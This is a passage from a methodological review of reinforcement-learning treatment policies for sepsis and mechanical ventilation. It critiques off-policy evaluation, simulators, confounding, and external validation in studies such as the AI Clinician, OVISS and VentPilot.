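$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{|\hat\mu_{a'} - \hat\mu_{a''}|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2_{a'}/n + \hat\sigma^2_{a''}/n}}$$

Here $\hat\mu_{a'}$ and $\hat\sigma^2_{a'}$ are the mean and variance of the weighted feature for treatment sequence $a'$, and $n$ is the number of patients. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.25 is acceptable, but the sepsis data did not meet this threshold.

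They also tested whether weighting at least improved the balance. With all 25 options, it did so for the first three steps in the training data and the first two in the test data. With only the five fluid levels, it did so for the first five steps in the training data and the first four in the test data. Beyond those steps, weighting made the groups less alike. Capping the weights, or dividing them by their sum, only appeared to solve the problem. Once nearly every patient's weight has reached the cap, all the weights are equal, and the result is the same as with no weighting.

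Spear and colleagues leave open whether the sepsis studies are biased, through hidden confounding or a poor model of the doctors' behaviour, or the metric is too noisy to assess long sequences. Several details make noise more likely. In the test data, the improvement ended after two steps with 25 options and after four steps with five options, and both give 625 possible sequences. When the researchers cut the training data to the size of the test data, the improvement ended equally early. The threshold of 0.25 is also too strict for this metric. It comes from versions that divide by a standard deviation, whereas this one divides by a standard error, so even perfectly balanced groups would average about 0.8 by chance.

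Another problem with the metric is that, after the first step, some of the imbalance it measures may be an effect of earlier treatment. Patients who have received a vasopressor for 12 hours should have higher blood pressure than patients who have received none, because the drug raises it. Correct weights do not remove this difference, because they remove only differences that existed before treatment.

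None of this shows that the studies are unbiased. The behaviour models were weak, and the researchers trained them to give rare treatments extra importance, which can distort the probabilities used for the weights. Spear and colleagues argue that failing the balance check can reveal hidden confounding, but they describe balance as necessary, not sufficient. Passing the check would not rule out bias, because analysts can compare only the features they have. In the invented example, mottled skin is missing from the records, and the estimate is nine points too high even though every recorded feature is perfectly balanced.

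### Describing the trial first

Epidemiologists try to prevent some of these errors by a method called *target trial emulation*. They first write the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer their question, and then copy each part of it as closely as the records allow. Spear and colleagues write that no study of reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment or for taking patients off ventilators had done this. Applied to the AI Clinician's task, it exposes several problems:

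| Part of the protocol | In the AI Clinician's data | Could a trial do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Patients with sepsis, except those whose doctors later withdrew treatment | No, because nobody knows at enrolment whose treatment will be withdrawn |
| When treatment by the policy starts | 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis | No, because nobody knows yet who will develop it |
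| What the policy prescribes | One of 25 dose ranges | Only after someone chooses an exact dose within each range |
| What counts as success | Survival at 90 days | Yes |

The first row matters most. Suppose a dose makes some patients worse, and their doctors and families then agree to stop treatment. Excluding these patients removes deaths that the dose caused, so the dose looks safer than it is. In a target trial, these patients would stay in the group they started in.

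Emulating a trial doesn't replace randomisation. The doctors in the earlier example would still have chosen the dose by looking at the patient's skin, so even a perfectly written protocol would lead to the same wrong answer.

### Learning to stop treatment

Including these patients creates a different risk. When doctors and family decide that a patient is dying, they may stop the vasopressor and provide only comfort care. In the data, this looks like a decision to lower the dose for an extremely ill patient. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tested whether an algorithm might copy that decision. The paper notes that between 0% and 84% of patients who die in intensive care have life-sustaining treatment withdrawn, depending on the study.

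Ren and Liao compared two models trained on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The first, a Medical Decision Transformer, learns to predict the doctors' doses and receives the patient's earlier doses as input. The second, their own design, doesn't receive earlier doses and also learns from outcomes. For each test patient, they replaced the lactate readings over the previous 24 hours with a single artificial value and left everything else unchanged. They then raised that value in 15 steps, from far below average to far above it. Guidelines recommend using lactate to guide resuscitation, so Ren and Liao expected higher values to lead to more treatment.

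| | Medical Decision Transformer | Ren and Liao's model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting doctors' doses | 0.0098 | 0.0742 |
| Value estimated by FQE | 65.29 ± 1.10 | 63.43 ± 0.84 |
| Treatment as lactate rose | Fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Rose steadily by about 10% |
| Rank correlation with lactate | −0.67 | +1.00 |

FQE gave a slightly higher value to the model that treated sicker patients less. In another test, the researchers lowered blood pressure, first alone and then while also raising heart rate and lactate. Their own model increased the vasopressor more steeply in the second case. The transformer responded almost the same way in both cases, and on MIMIC-IV it gave less vasopressor when the other signs were also worse.

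The test found worrying behaviour that neither standard score detected, but its cause is less certain. The data don't show which patients were receiving comfort care, so Ren and Liao could not check whether the transformer had learned from them. They also followed Komorowski and colleagues' data preparation, and if they kept its rule excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn, few comfort-care patients would have remained. The model may instead have extrapolated badly, because the artificial patients had extremely high lactate with otherwise unchanged measurements, which is rare. The lactate results come from one training run per model. They also combine fluids and vasopressors into one number, so they don't show which treatment fell.

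Passing the test doesn't prove that a model has learned the treatment's effect correctly either. Patients whose vasopressors are stopped for comfort care usually die soon afterwards, so an algorithm that learns from outcomes could treat the low dose as the cause of death. It would then recommend more vasopressor for sicker patients and pass the test, whether or not the drug helps them.

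## How far do the rankings of methods change with the study's design?

Most papers on learned treatment policies end by ranking a new algorithm above older ones and above the doctors. Luo and colleagues tested how much such rankings change with the study's design. They used one set of sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and one definition of the state and the treatments, and varied the reward, the metric and the group of patients. Theirs appears to be the largest published comparison on this task.

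### Ten policies on the same patients

Five of the policies were *naive*, meaning that they follow a fixed rule and ignore the patient's condition:

- no drug, the lowest level of both fluid and vasopressor
- maximum drug, the highest level of both
- alternating, a coin toss between no drug and maximum drug at each step
- random, with all 25 combinations equally likely
- weighted, with a fixed probability for each combination, based on how often doctors chose it

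The sixth policy was a neural network with a memory of earlier steps, trained by supervised learning to imitate the doctors. The other four were the reinforcement learning methods conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL), batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) and a deep Q-network (DQN). DQN was the only one of the four without a safeguard against overrating rare treatments.

Four of the nine metrics measure agreement with the doctors. They are the errors in the fluid and vasopressor doses and two F1 scores, which run from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The other five estimate the policy's value, using WIS, three variants of it (resampling the patients, capping the weights, or both) and a doubly robust estimator. Luo and colleagues calculated all nine on the whole test set and on 12 subgroups, under three rewards and with five random seeds, for a total of 10 × 9 ×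 13 × 3 × 5 = 17,550 evaluations. That total overstates the independent evidence, because the naive policies involve no training and four of the five value estimates are forms of WIS.

These are the WIS scores on the whole test set. The doctors' score is the average reward that their patients actually earned:

| Policy | Outcome reward | SOFA and lactate reward | NEWS2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
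| No drug | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Maximum drug | −89.05 | −12.25 | −4.62 |
| Alternating | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |
| Random | 86.80 | 16.26 | −3.84 |
| Weighted | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
| Supervised learning | 86.66 | 15.49 | −4.22 |
| DQN | 87.62 | 12.41 | −3.79 |
| CQL | 89.37 | 13.84 | −4.10 |
| IQL | 84.29 | 10.24 | −5.83 |
| BCQ | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.58 |

Under either the outcome reward or the SOFA and lactate reward, every policy except maximum drug beats the doctors, even the policy that picks treatments at random. Under the NEWS2 reward, five policies beat the doctors, and the weighted policy ranks first.

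Luo and colleagues summarised all nine metrics by counting a *win* each time a policy had the best average score on a metric. DQN won most often under NEWS2, and CQL won most often under the outcome reward. Under the SOFA and lactate reward, supervised learning won more often than any reinforcement learning policy.

Counting wins, however, mixes two different qualities. With the SOFA and lactate reward, supervised learning has the best average on five metrics, but four of them measure agreement with doctors, which it was trained to achieve. CQL's four wins under the outcome reward are on WIS and its three variants, so they count as little more than one result.

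A policy's rank can change sharply with the choice of estimator. Under the outcome reward, the maximum-drug policy ranks last of ten by weighted importance sampling (WIS) and second by the doubly robust estimator. The same happens under the SOFA and lactate reward. With the outcome reward, the doubly robust estimates for all ten policies lie between −0.95 and −0.35, while the observed return under the doctors' treatment was 61.54 on the same scale.

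### Subgroups where reinforcement learning did better

Luo and colleagues grouped patients by how fast their NEWS2 score changed during the stay and how much it fluctuated. Reinforcement learning did better in some of these subgroups than overall. Their main example is patients who improved quickly but unevenly. For these patients, CQL scored −1.90 by WIS under the NEWS2 reward, compared with −3.01 for supervised learning and −3.41 for the doctors. CQL also agreed with the doctors slightly more often than supervised learning did (F1 of 0.33 against 0.31), although its doubly robust score was a little lower. The researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning could find better treatment for particular kinds of patient.

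These subgroups are not strong enough evidence for that conclusion. Nobody knows on arrival whether a patient will improve quickly, so a doctor could not use the subgroup to decide whom to treat by the policy. Treatment can also affect how fast a patient improves, so dividing patients this way partly sorts them by the result of treatment. The estimates for the smaller groups are also implausible. Among patients who got worse quickly and steadily, the doctors' average return under the outcome reward was 23.02, while the alternating policy, which chooses between no treatment and the maximum dose with equal probability, scored 94.80, which would mean that almost none of these patients would die under it.

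Luo and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used one dataset and one way of forming subgroups, and suggest dividing patients by their condition on arrival instead. They also did not account for patients with more than one equally good treatment. Their reinforcement learning policies used a single linear layer, to keep network design from affecting the comparison. The supervised policy was a recurrent network, so some of its advantage may come from the network rather than from imitation.

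### When a fixed rule beats the doctors

The naive policies' high scores seem to come from a single patient. In the subgroup that improved quickly and steadily, the maximum-drug, random and weighted policies all have the same three WIS scores, 86.87, 16.43 and −3.78, which are also the weighted policy's scores on the whole test set. Policies that prescribe so differently can hardly have the same weighted average unless one patient carries nearly all the weight. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a survivor with 15 decisions earns 100 × 0.99¹⁴ = 86.87, so this patient apparently survived and stayed for 15 steps.

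Resampling supports this explanation. A resampled dataset omits any given patient about 37% of the time, so an estimate that depends on one patient should change a lot between resamples. Over 100 resamples, the weighted policy averaged 54.60 under the outcome reward and −4.73 under NEWS2, both below the doctors' scores. Capping the weights at 1 did not change the policy's original scores.

The weighted policy may also differ from its description, because it seems to favour the treatments that doctors chose least often. Luo and colleagues print probabilities under which it would choose no drug 0.14% of the time. But the no-drug policy agreed with the doctors fairly often, with an F1 score of about 0.20, while the weighted policy scored 0.00. Inverting the printed probabilities and rescaling them gives no drug a frequency of 20%, which fits these scores. If the policy does favour rare treatments,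 the five smallest printed probabilities, which add up to 0.9%, belong to the five most common combinations and not to the rarest. The rarest combination would then account for about 0.2% of the doctors' decisions.

Luo and colleagues use naive policies to check the estimator. They expect trained clinicians to do better than a rule that ignores the patient, so an estimator that ranks the rule higher is probably wrong. This check doesn't require knowing any policy's true value. In intensive care, the premise that clinicians do better than random treatment is hard to dispute.

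For other rules, a score above the doctors' is weaker evidence that the estimator is wrong. In the Singapore diabetes data, doctors left the prescription unchanged at about half the visits where blood sugar was too high, so a rule that always stepped up treatment might really control blood sugar better. The fault can also lie in the reward rather than the estimator. Under the NEWS2 reward, an early death can score above a slow recovery, so a bad policy could truly earn a higher reward than the doctors.

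An estimator that clearly fails on a naive policy may still work on others. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) can use more of the data when a policy resembles what doctors do, and random treatment doesn't. But a win for a naive policy shows that a bad policy can get a high score, so a high score alone can't establish that a learned policy is good.

Seeing a naive policy lose isn't reassuring either, because confounding by indication would make the maximum-drug policy score badly even if the drugs had done no harm.

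### The dispute over the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician paper already contained this warning sign. It estimated the value of giving no drug, alongside the values for the doctors and the learned policy. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that giving no drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models.

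Jeter and colleagues blamed importance sampling, which had produced the same result for Gottesman and colleagues. Suppose 20 of 100 patients are very ill, and all 20 receive a vasopressor and 12 die. The other 80 receive no vasopressor and 4 die. The survival rate under the doctors' treatment is 84%. A policy of never giving vasopressors matches the doctors' decisions only for the 80 milder cases, so its estimated survival is 95%. Jeter and colleagues argued that a learned policy's estimated survival can rise in the same way if it disagrees with the doctors about how to treat the patients most likely to die.

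They also rebuilt the method without the original code, which they had requested but not yet received. They used one-hour steps and 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20 for the doctors. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, or about 30% mortality. Yet the policy recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the usual target for much of a 15-hour period.

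Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, so it could not show whether their results were reproducible. They objected to drawing conclusions from one patient, whose own doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor dose. They also said that excluding everyone who never received a vasopressor removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start one. These objections are fair, and the rebuilt model provides little evidence about the original.

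In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues accept that WIS evaluates the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, and conclude that its score can't be compared with the doctors'. They argue that the learned policy can't have benefited from the same bias, because it gives more vasopressor than the doctors did. This rules out the simplest version of the problem, in which the policy scores well by withholding treatment. But a patient counts for less in the estimate when the policy disagrees with the doctor, whether it gives more drug or less. They give no figures on how ill the heavily weighted patients were, which could settle whether the learned policy's score has the same bias.

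Jeter and colleagues also asked for evidence that the table of transition probabilities fitted the data. In response, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in reality, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42.

If analysts count how often each state follows another in a set of complete records, a simulation based on those counts will reproduce the records' death rate and average length of stay, whether or not the Markov assumption holds. Every patient who enters a state in the records also leaves it or reaches an end point, so the totals have to balance. Matching these figures is therefore weak evidence that the simulation would be accurate under a different policy.

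### A "superhuman" result

Three years later, a paper claimed in its title to have surpassed the doctors. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, set out to answer some of the criticisms of the AI Clinician. They shortened the time step to one hour and used an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of only the average. They also avoided importance sampling. Instead, they divided the patients into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%), built a simulator from the transition counts in each, and ran 10,000 simulated patients through it:

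| Simulated recovery rate | Doctors | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, training simulator | 88.47% | 99.80% |
| 90 days, test simulator | 85.41% | 88.76% |
| 28 days, training simulator | 89.63% | 99.95% |
| 28 days, test simulator | 89.57% | 87.08% |

The claim rests on the 90-day result in the test simulator, where the policy is 3.35 percentage points ahead of the doctors. But on 28-day survival, the same method is 2.49 points behind them. The doctors' 90-day figure differs by 3.06 points between the two simulators, which differ only in which patients went into each. A random split of the patients can therefore produce a difference nearly as large as the policy's gain. When Böck and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random splits, recovery in the test simulators fell to the doctors' level of about 90%.

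They also had to alter the policy before testing it, because always choosing the best action sometimes made simulated patients cycle through the same states forever. The tested version chose the best action half the time, the second-best a quarter of the time, and so on.

We can't tell from these studies whether Böck and colleagues' policy is better than the AI Clinician, because neither study scored the other's policy. Böck and colleagues used 600 patient states instead of 750, based them on 53 measurements instead of 48, and filled in missing values by a new method. They reported recovery in a simulator, while the AI Clinician's headline values came from WIS and concerned death in hospital. The only common reference point is the doctors' results, which were measured differently and on different patients. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data, 18.9% of patients were dead at 90 days, compared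 with 11.5% and 14.6% in the two simulators.

### Simulators with a known answer

A shared simulator removes many of these differences. Researchers can run any policy on the same artificial patients, measure its value directly, and check whether off-policy evaluation would have predicted that value. Four such benchmarks for treatment decisions appeared between 2024 and 2026.

*DTR-Bench* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) simulates chemotherapy, radiotherapy, blood-sugar control in diabetes, and sepsis to test how algorithms cope with noisy or missing measurements and with patients who differ in how they process or respond to a drug. Performance fell to varying degrees, and some algorithms never settled on a policy. Giving the algorithm a sequence of past observations did not consistently help, which matches the mixed results for history encoders on real sepsis records.

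*EpiCare* (Hargrave, Spaeth and Grosenick, 2024) generates artificial diseases that aren't modeled on any particular real one. Each has several hidden states that produce overlapping symptoms. A treatment that works in one state may fail in another, and the program choosing among the 16 treatments is given only the symptoms. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists settings in which remission adds 64 points, an adverse event subtracts 64, and treatment subtracts between 1 and 4.

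For each of eight diseases, Hargrave and colleagues simulated a randomised trial with 131,072 patients and trained several offline algorithms on the results. They compared the algorithms with a simulated standard of care, a doctor who knows how well each treatment works on average but can't tell which hidden state the patient is in. CQL did best, and DQN and IQL also beat the standard of care. DQN earned more reward than IQL but caused more adverse events, so their ranking depends on whether reward or safety matters more.

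The advantage depended on the amount of data. Hargrave and colleagues conclude that it does not extend to the small and medium-sized datasets typical of healthcare. Their training sets had almost eight times as many patients as the AI Clinician's training data had admissions.

They also found that off-policy evaluation could not be trusted to predict how a policy would perform, whether it used ordinary or weighted importance sampling, the per-decision version of either, or the direct method. Hidden confounding can't explain this failure, because the simulated trial assigned treatments at random, regardless of the patient's hidden state. In hospital records, confounding would be a further source of error.

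Tang and Wiens had more encouraging results, also with random treatment, but in their simulator the program had access to everything that affected the outcome, and there were 8 treatments instead of 16. Tang and Wiens's best estimator, FQE, also isn't listed under that name in EpiCare. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they show that a simulator's design can determine whether an estimator looks usable.

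Studies that use the same simulator aren't necessarily comparable, either. Hargrave and colleagues generated their EpiCare training data with a randomised trial. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) also used EpiCare, but generated the data with the standard-of-care policy. Algorithms in that study learned from a narrower range of treatment choices, so their scores can't be compared with those Hargrave and colleagues reported.

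### Simulators built from patient records

ICU-Sepsis is much closer to the AI Clinician. To build it, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) followed Komorowski and colleagues' procedure on about 17,000 patients from MIMIC-III. They published the resulting table of transition probabilities, with 716 states and 25 treatments, which anyone can download without applying for access to patient data. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, so a policy's value is its survival rate. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions with different random clusterings, found no significant differences between them, and chose one as the standard.

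Random treatment gives a survival rate of 78% in this simulator, and the best possible policy gives 88%. Among the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III patients, 81.1% survived according to the original paper and 77.5% according to the reply. Random treatment in the simulator therefore gives about the same survival rate as real doctors achieved.

Part of the reason is that the simulator replaces rare choices with more common ones. If doctors gave a treatment no more than 20 times in some state, choosing it has the same effect as picking at random among the treatments they gave more often. In effect, a "random" policy therefore uses only treatments that doctors regularly gave similar patients. The counts also carry over any confounding in the records. For both reasons, the 10-point gap between random and optimal treatment does not estimate how many lives better dosing could save. Choudhary and colleagues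 state that nobody should use the simulator to guide medical practice.

In *MedGym* (June 2026), Wang, Kawano and colleagues object that the earlier benchmarks all advance in fixed time steps. For sepsis, they model six measurements from MIMIC-III patients. A physiological equation predicts how these change, and a neural network learns to correct the prediction. The model can predict a patient's state after any length of time directly from the current state and a treatment. A second setting covers acute low blood pressure and uses a synthetic dataset.

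Wang and colleagues use simulated patients to compare policies that act at fixed intervals with policies that also choose when to act next. They also compare one policy for everyone with policies for clusters of similar patients and for individuals. Both the timing and the degree of personalisation materially changed how well treatment worked in the simulator. Running the policies on simulated patients measures their performance directly but doesn't test whether off-policy evaluation would have predicted it.

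Each individual model learns from one patient's record, which covers only one course of treatment. Its predictions for very different doses depend on the equation or on extrapolation, so a policy that looks ideal for the simulated patient may be exploiting an error in the model.

Every simulator built from records has some version of this problem. For example, Böck and colleagues' policy achieved 99.80% recovery in the simulator it had learned from, but 88.76% in one built the same way from other patients at the same hospital. Running a policy in a simulator gives its exact value there, but its value for real patients depends on whether they respond to treatment as the simulator assumes.

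Failure in a simulator is stronger evidence about a method than success. If an estimator can't rank policies after a perfectly randomised trial with 131,072 patients, there is little reason to trust it on a few thousand hospital records with selective treatment. Successes and rankings of algorithms carry over less easily to other settings. In EpiCare, methods that estimate the value of each treatment beat those that train a separate network to choose treatments. Hargrave and colleagues note that the second kind is mainly useful when there are very many possible actions or when doses are continuous, as they are in MedGym and in clinical practice.

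## Do learned policies hold up in other hospitals and in prospective tests?

Most learned policies have been scored on patients from the database that supplied the training data, often the same Boston hospital. Researchers can look for stronger evidence in three ways:

| Test | Who chose the treatment | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy evaluation on a second database | Doctors who had never seen the policy | The first estimate wasn't a fluke of one group of patients | Whether both estimates have the same bias |
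| Comparison by agreement with the policy | Doctors who had never seen the policy | Patients treated as the policy recommends did better | Whether they would have done better anyway |
| Randomised trial | The policy in one group, doctors in the other | Using the policy changes outcomes | Whether the same would happen in very different hospitals |

### The same error in a second hospital

Researchers can easily check a prediction model in a new hospital by comparing its predictions with what happens to patients. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes an independent check of this kind on the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert. The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Researchers can't check a treatment policy this way, because no patient in the second hospital was treated under it. They have to estimate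 its value there again, under the same untestable assumptions as before.

Take the earlier example of unrecorded mottled skin, in which giving everyone the low dose would lower survival from 70% to 65%. Suppose researchers evaluate this policy in three hospitals whose patients are alike but whose doctors respond to mottling to different degrees:

| Hospital | High dose if skin is mottled | High dose if skin is normal | Estimated survival under the low-dose policy | Actual survival |
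|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 74% | 70% |
| Second | 70% | 30% | 71% | 70% |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 65% | 70% |

Data from the second hospital appear to confirm that the low dose is better. Only data from the third show that this is wrong, because doctors there ignore the skin when they choose a dose. External validation is therefore most informative at hospitals where doctors choose treatments differently from those at the first, but such hospitals are rare because treating sicker patients more intensively is normal practice almost everywhere.

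*Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reports that VentAI, a policy for ventilator settings, had an estimated value of 83.3 in one database and 84.1 in a second, which covered 25,086 periods of ventilation, compared with 51.1 for the clinicians. A policy that had only memorised chance patterns in the first database should have done worse in the second, but a bias that both databases share would also produce similar scores.

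Even a correctly estimated effect may not hold in another population. Whether it does, known as its *transportability*, depends on the patients, the other care they receive and how the hospital keeps its records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that medical practice changes over time, which can make an older model less accurate. The diagnosis itself can also differ between databases. Murray and colleagues argue that researchers can't use the current criteria to identify septic shock reliably in MIMIC-IV or eICU-CRD, a public database from many US hospitals, although both are standard choices for external validation.

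### Steroids in two databases

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, tested a policy for steroids, which dampen inflammation but can also weaken the defence against infection. They trained it with conservative Q-learning on 3,070 patients from MIMIC-IV. Each step lasted a day, for up to seven days, and the policy chose among ten dose levels. They then applied it unchanged to 372 patients from eICU-CRD and used FQE in both databases:

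| Database | Patients who died | Learned policy (95% interval) | Clinicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 38.6% | 1.94 (1.91 to 1.96) | 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) |
| eICU-CRD | 32.3% | 1.82 (1.78 to 1.85) | 1.71 (1.67 to 1.74) |

The policy scores about 0.1 higher than the clinicians in both, and the intervals don't overlap. But the values can't be right. The main reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, so with 38.6% of patients dying, the clinicians' average should be 0.614 − 0.386, or about 0.23. Even a policy that saved everyone could not score above 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried a reward with additions for lower SOFA scores and for reducing high blood sugar, but these are too small to explain the difference. A fall in SOFA from 6, the median in MIMIC-IV, to zero would add only 0.15.

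The clinicians also score lower in eICU-CRD, even though fewer patients died there. FQE therefore seems to have overestimated the clinicians' value by more than one point in both databases, which is over ten times the policy's apparent advantage. The narrow intervals do not reflect this apparent error.

The choice of patients creates a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues excluded everyone with no record of receiving a steroid and everyone with fewer than three days of observations. A doctor deciding on the first day can't know who will meet either condition. The policy mainly recommends giving steroids less often (on the first day in eICU-CRD, to 21.5% of patients instead of 46.5%), yet every patient in the data received one at some point. The state's 17 variables also omit the vasopressor dose, although doctors often add a steroid because vasopressors aren't working well enough. The SOFA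 score captures the dose only roughly. Zhang and colleagues describe the policy as a source of hypotheses rather than a causal treatment rule.

### Why agreement with a policy is an association

Researchers often back up a policy's estimated value by making a more intuitive comparison, checking whether patients did better when their doctors happened to treat them as the policy recommends. A recent example is the study of VentPilot, a system for ventilator settings, published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), the study included 4,296 adults. The researchers used 3,002 patients from a hospital in Seoul to develop the system, 283 from the same hospital to validate it, and 1,011 from the Mayo Clinic in the United States for external validation.

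After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. FQE also estimated a higher reward for VentPilot than for the clinicians, but that reward is not measured in days. No patients had been assigned to treatment guided by VentPilot.

Differences of this size can arise when a policy has no effect at all. Take 200 invented patients, half with lungs that are easy to ventilate and half with lungs that are hard to ventilate:

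| Patients | Number | Share treated as the policy recommends | Ventilator-free days, whatever the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to ventilate | 100 | 80% | 22 |
| Hard to ventilate | 100 | 40% | 12 |

The patients whose care agreed with the policy include 80 easy and 40 hard cases, and average 18.7 ventilator-free days. The other patients include 20 easy and 60 hard cases, and average 14.5 days. The policy appears to add 4.2 days only because doctors and algorithms tend to agree on easy cases.

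Weighting would remove this difference if the records showed which patients were hard to ventilate. Nonalgorithmic similarly argues that doctors in the VentPilot data may have chosen settings because of changes that the data captured poorly, and that their choices may have matched VentPilot's more often in patients who were easier to manage. VentPilot's developers acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and call for further clinical evaluation.

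The AI Clinician's finding that mortality was lowest near the recommended doses has the same weakness. Best Practice AI's *Researchers develop a model to provide individualised and clinically interpretable treatment decisions* quotes a median shortfall of 0.13 µg/kg/min among patients given less vasopressor than the policy recommended. The gap between the given and recommended doses can be large only if one of them is high, and both tend to be high in the sickest patients.

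### OVISS in 227 other hospitals

OVISS, the study of when to add vasopressin, has the most extensive external validation of these studies. Kalimouttou and colleagues used 14,453 patients with septic shock from 232 hospitals:

| Group | Patients | Hospitals | Died in hospital | Doctors started vasopressin | Rule would start it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, used to learn the rule | 3,608 | 5 | 44% | 25% | – |
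| California, internal validation | 628 | Same 5 | 41% | 24% | – |
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 1 | 38% | 48% | 87% |
| eICU-CRD | 910 | 208 | 28% | 20% | 89% |
| Pittsburgh | 6,251 | 18 | 43% | 24% | 87% |

Doctors' use of vasopressin varied widely between databases, which makes a shared bias somewhat less likely than if practice had been uniform. A shared bias is still possible, because doctors in every hospital may have reserved the drug for patients who looked worse.

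Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's value to be 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 Californian validation patients, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129), so the result was least certain in the hospitals where the rule was learned. The part of the reward for death in hospital improved by 29 points, which can't be a simple count of deaths avoided because the penalty for a death was only 20.

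The agreement analysis checked for each hour whether the doctor's decision matched the rule, and weighted patients to adjust for the recorded factors that influenced each decision. This makes it more careful than a comparison of two groups at the end of their stay. It produced the odds ratio of 0.81 for death mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). But doctors rarely matched the rule's timing exactly. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it at some point, only 338 received it in the recommended hour.

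Agreement was also associated with much lower odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). That interval is suspiciously narrow. At most 1,923 patients in the external databases received kidney support, so even ideal data could give an interval no narrower than about 0.43 to 0.51. The analysis may have counted hours on dialysis as separate patients.

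### How robust is the OVISS result?

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46 for the association with mortality. When an outcome is common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, here 0.90. Turning this round gives 1.11, and the usual formula then gives

$$E = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

An unrecorded factor that made both agreement and death 46% more or less likely could therefore explain the whole association. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. In the invented example, mottled skin made a high dose four times as likely and death at least two and a half times as likely. Murray and colleagues list several real candidates missing from the data, including the choice of antibiotics and whether doctors had removed or drained the source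 of the infection.

The study also included two *falsification tests*, which look for associations that shouldn't exist. The first checked whether agreement with the rule predicted death in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found no clear association (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This test would not detect confounding by severity, because sicker patients are no more likely to die in odd-numbered hours than in even-numbered ones. The second evaluated starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock, and also found no clear association (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). This result is hard to interpret. The rule starts vasopressin at a median of four hours, so if earlier vasopressin saves lives, starting it at two hours might help some patients.

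Some of the study's checks weakened the result. After adjustment for features of the intensive-care unit and hospital, the odds ratio in Pittsburgh was 0.87 (interval 0.75 to 1.01). With two-hour instead of one-hour steps, the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant.

The learned rule did better than three simpler ones, such as starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min. Murray and colleagues object that all three start the drug later than current guidelines suggest. They propose a threshold of 0.25 µg/kg/min instead, or six hours from the onset of shock. Comparison with such rules matters because the learned rule would give vasopressin to so many patients. If starting early in nearly everyone works equally well, the benefit doesn't come from tailoring treatment to the patient.

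Critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do (quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*).

### What trials of vasopressin can add

Randomised trials have tested vasopressin, but not the learned rule for when to start it. The Bottom Line notes that earlier trials, most importantly VASST and VANISH, found no significant reduction in deaths. VANISH is especially relevant because it started vasopressin early. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, the median norepinephrine dose when VANISH started vasopressin was about 0.16 µg/kg/min, slightly lower than the 0.20 at which the OVISS rule would start it.

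These trials don't refute OVISS. Its odds ratio corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is within the confidence interval from the pooled trials that Murray and colleagues cite. In VASST, patients with less severe shock also seemed to benefit more, although Kalimouttou and colleagues report that the difference between severity groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a comment on another observational study of public databases, concludes that the severity of shock matters more for outcomes than any fixed time limit for starting the drug.

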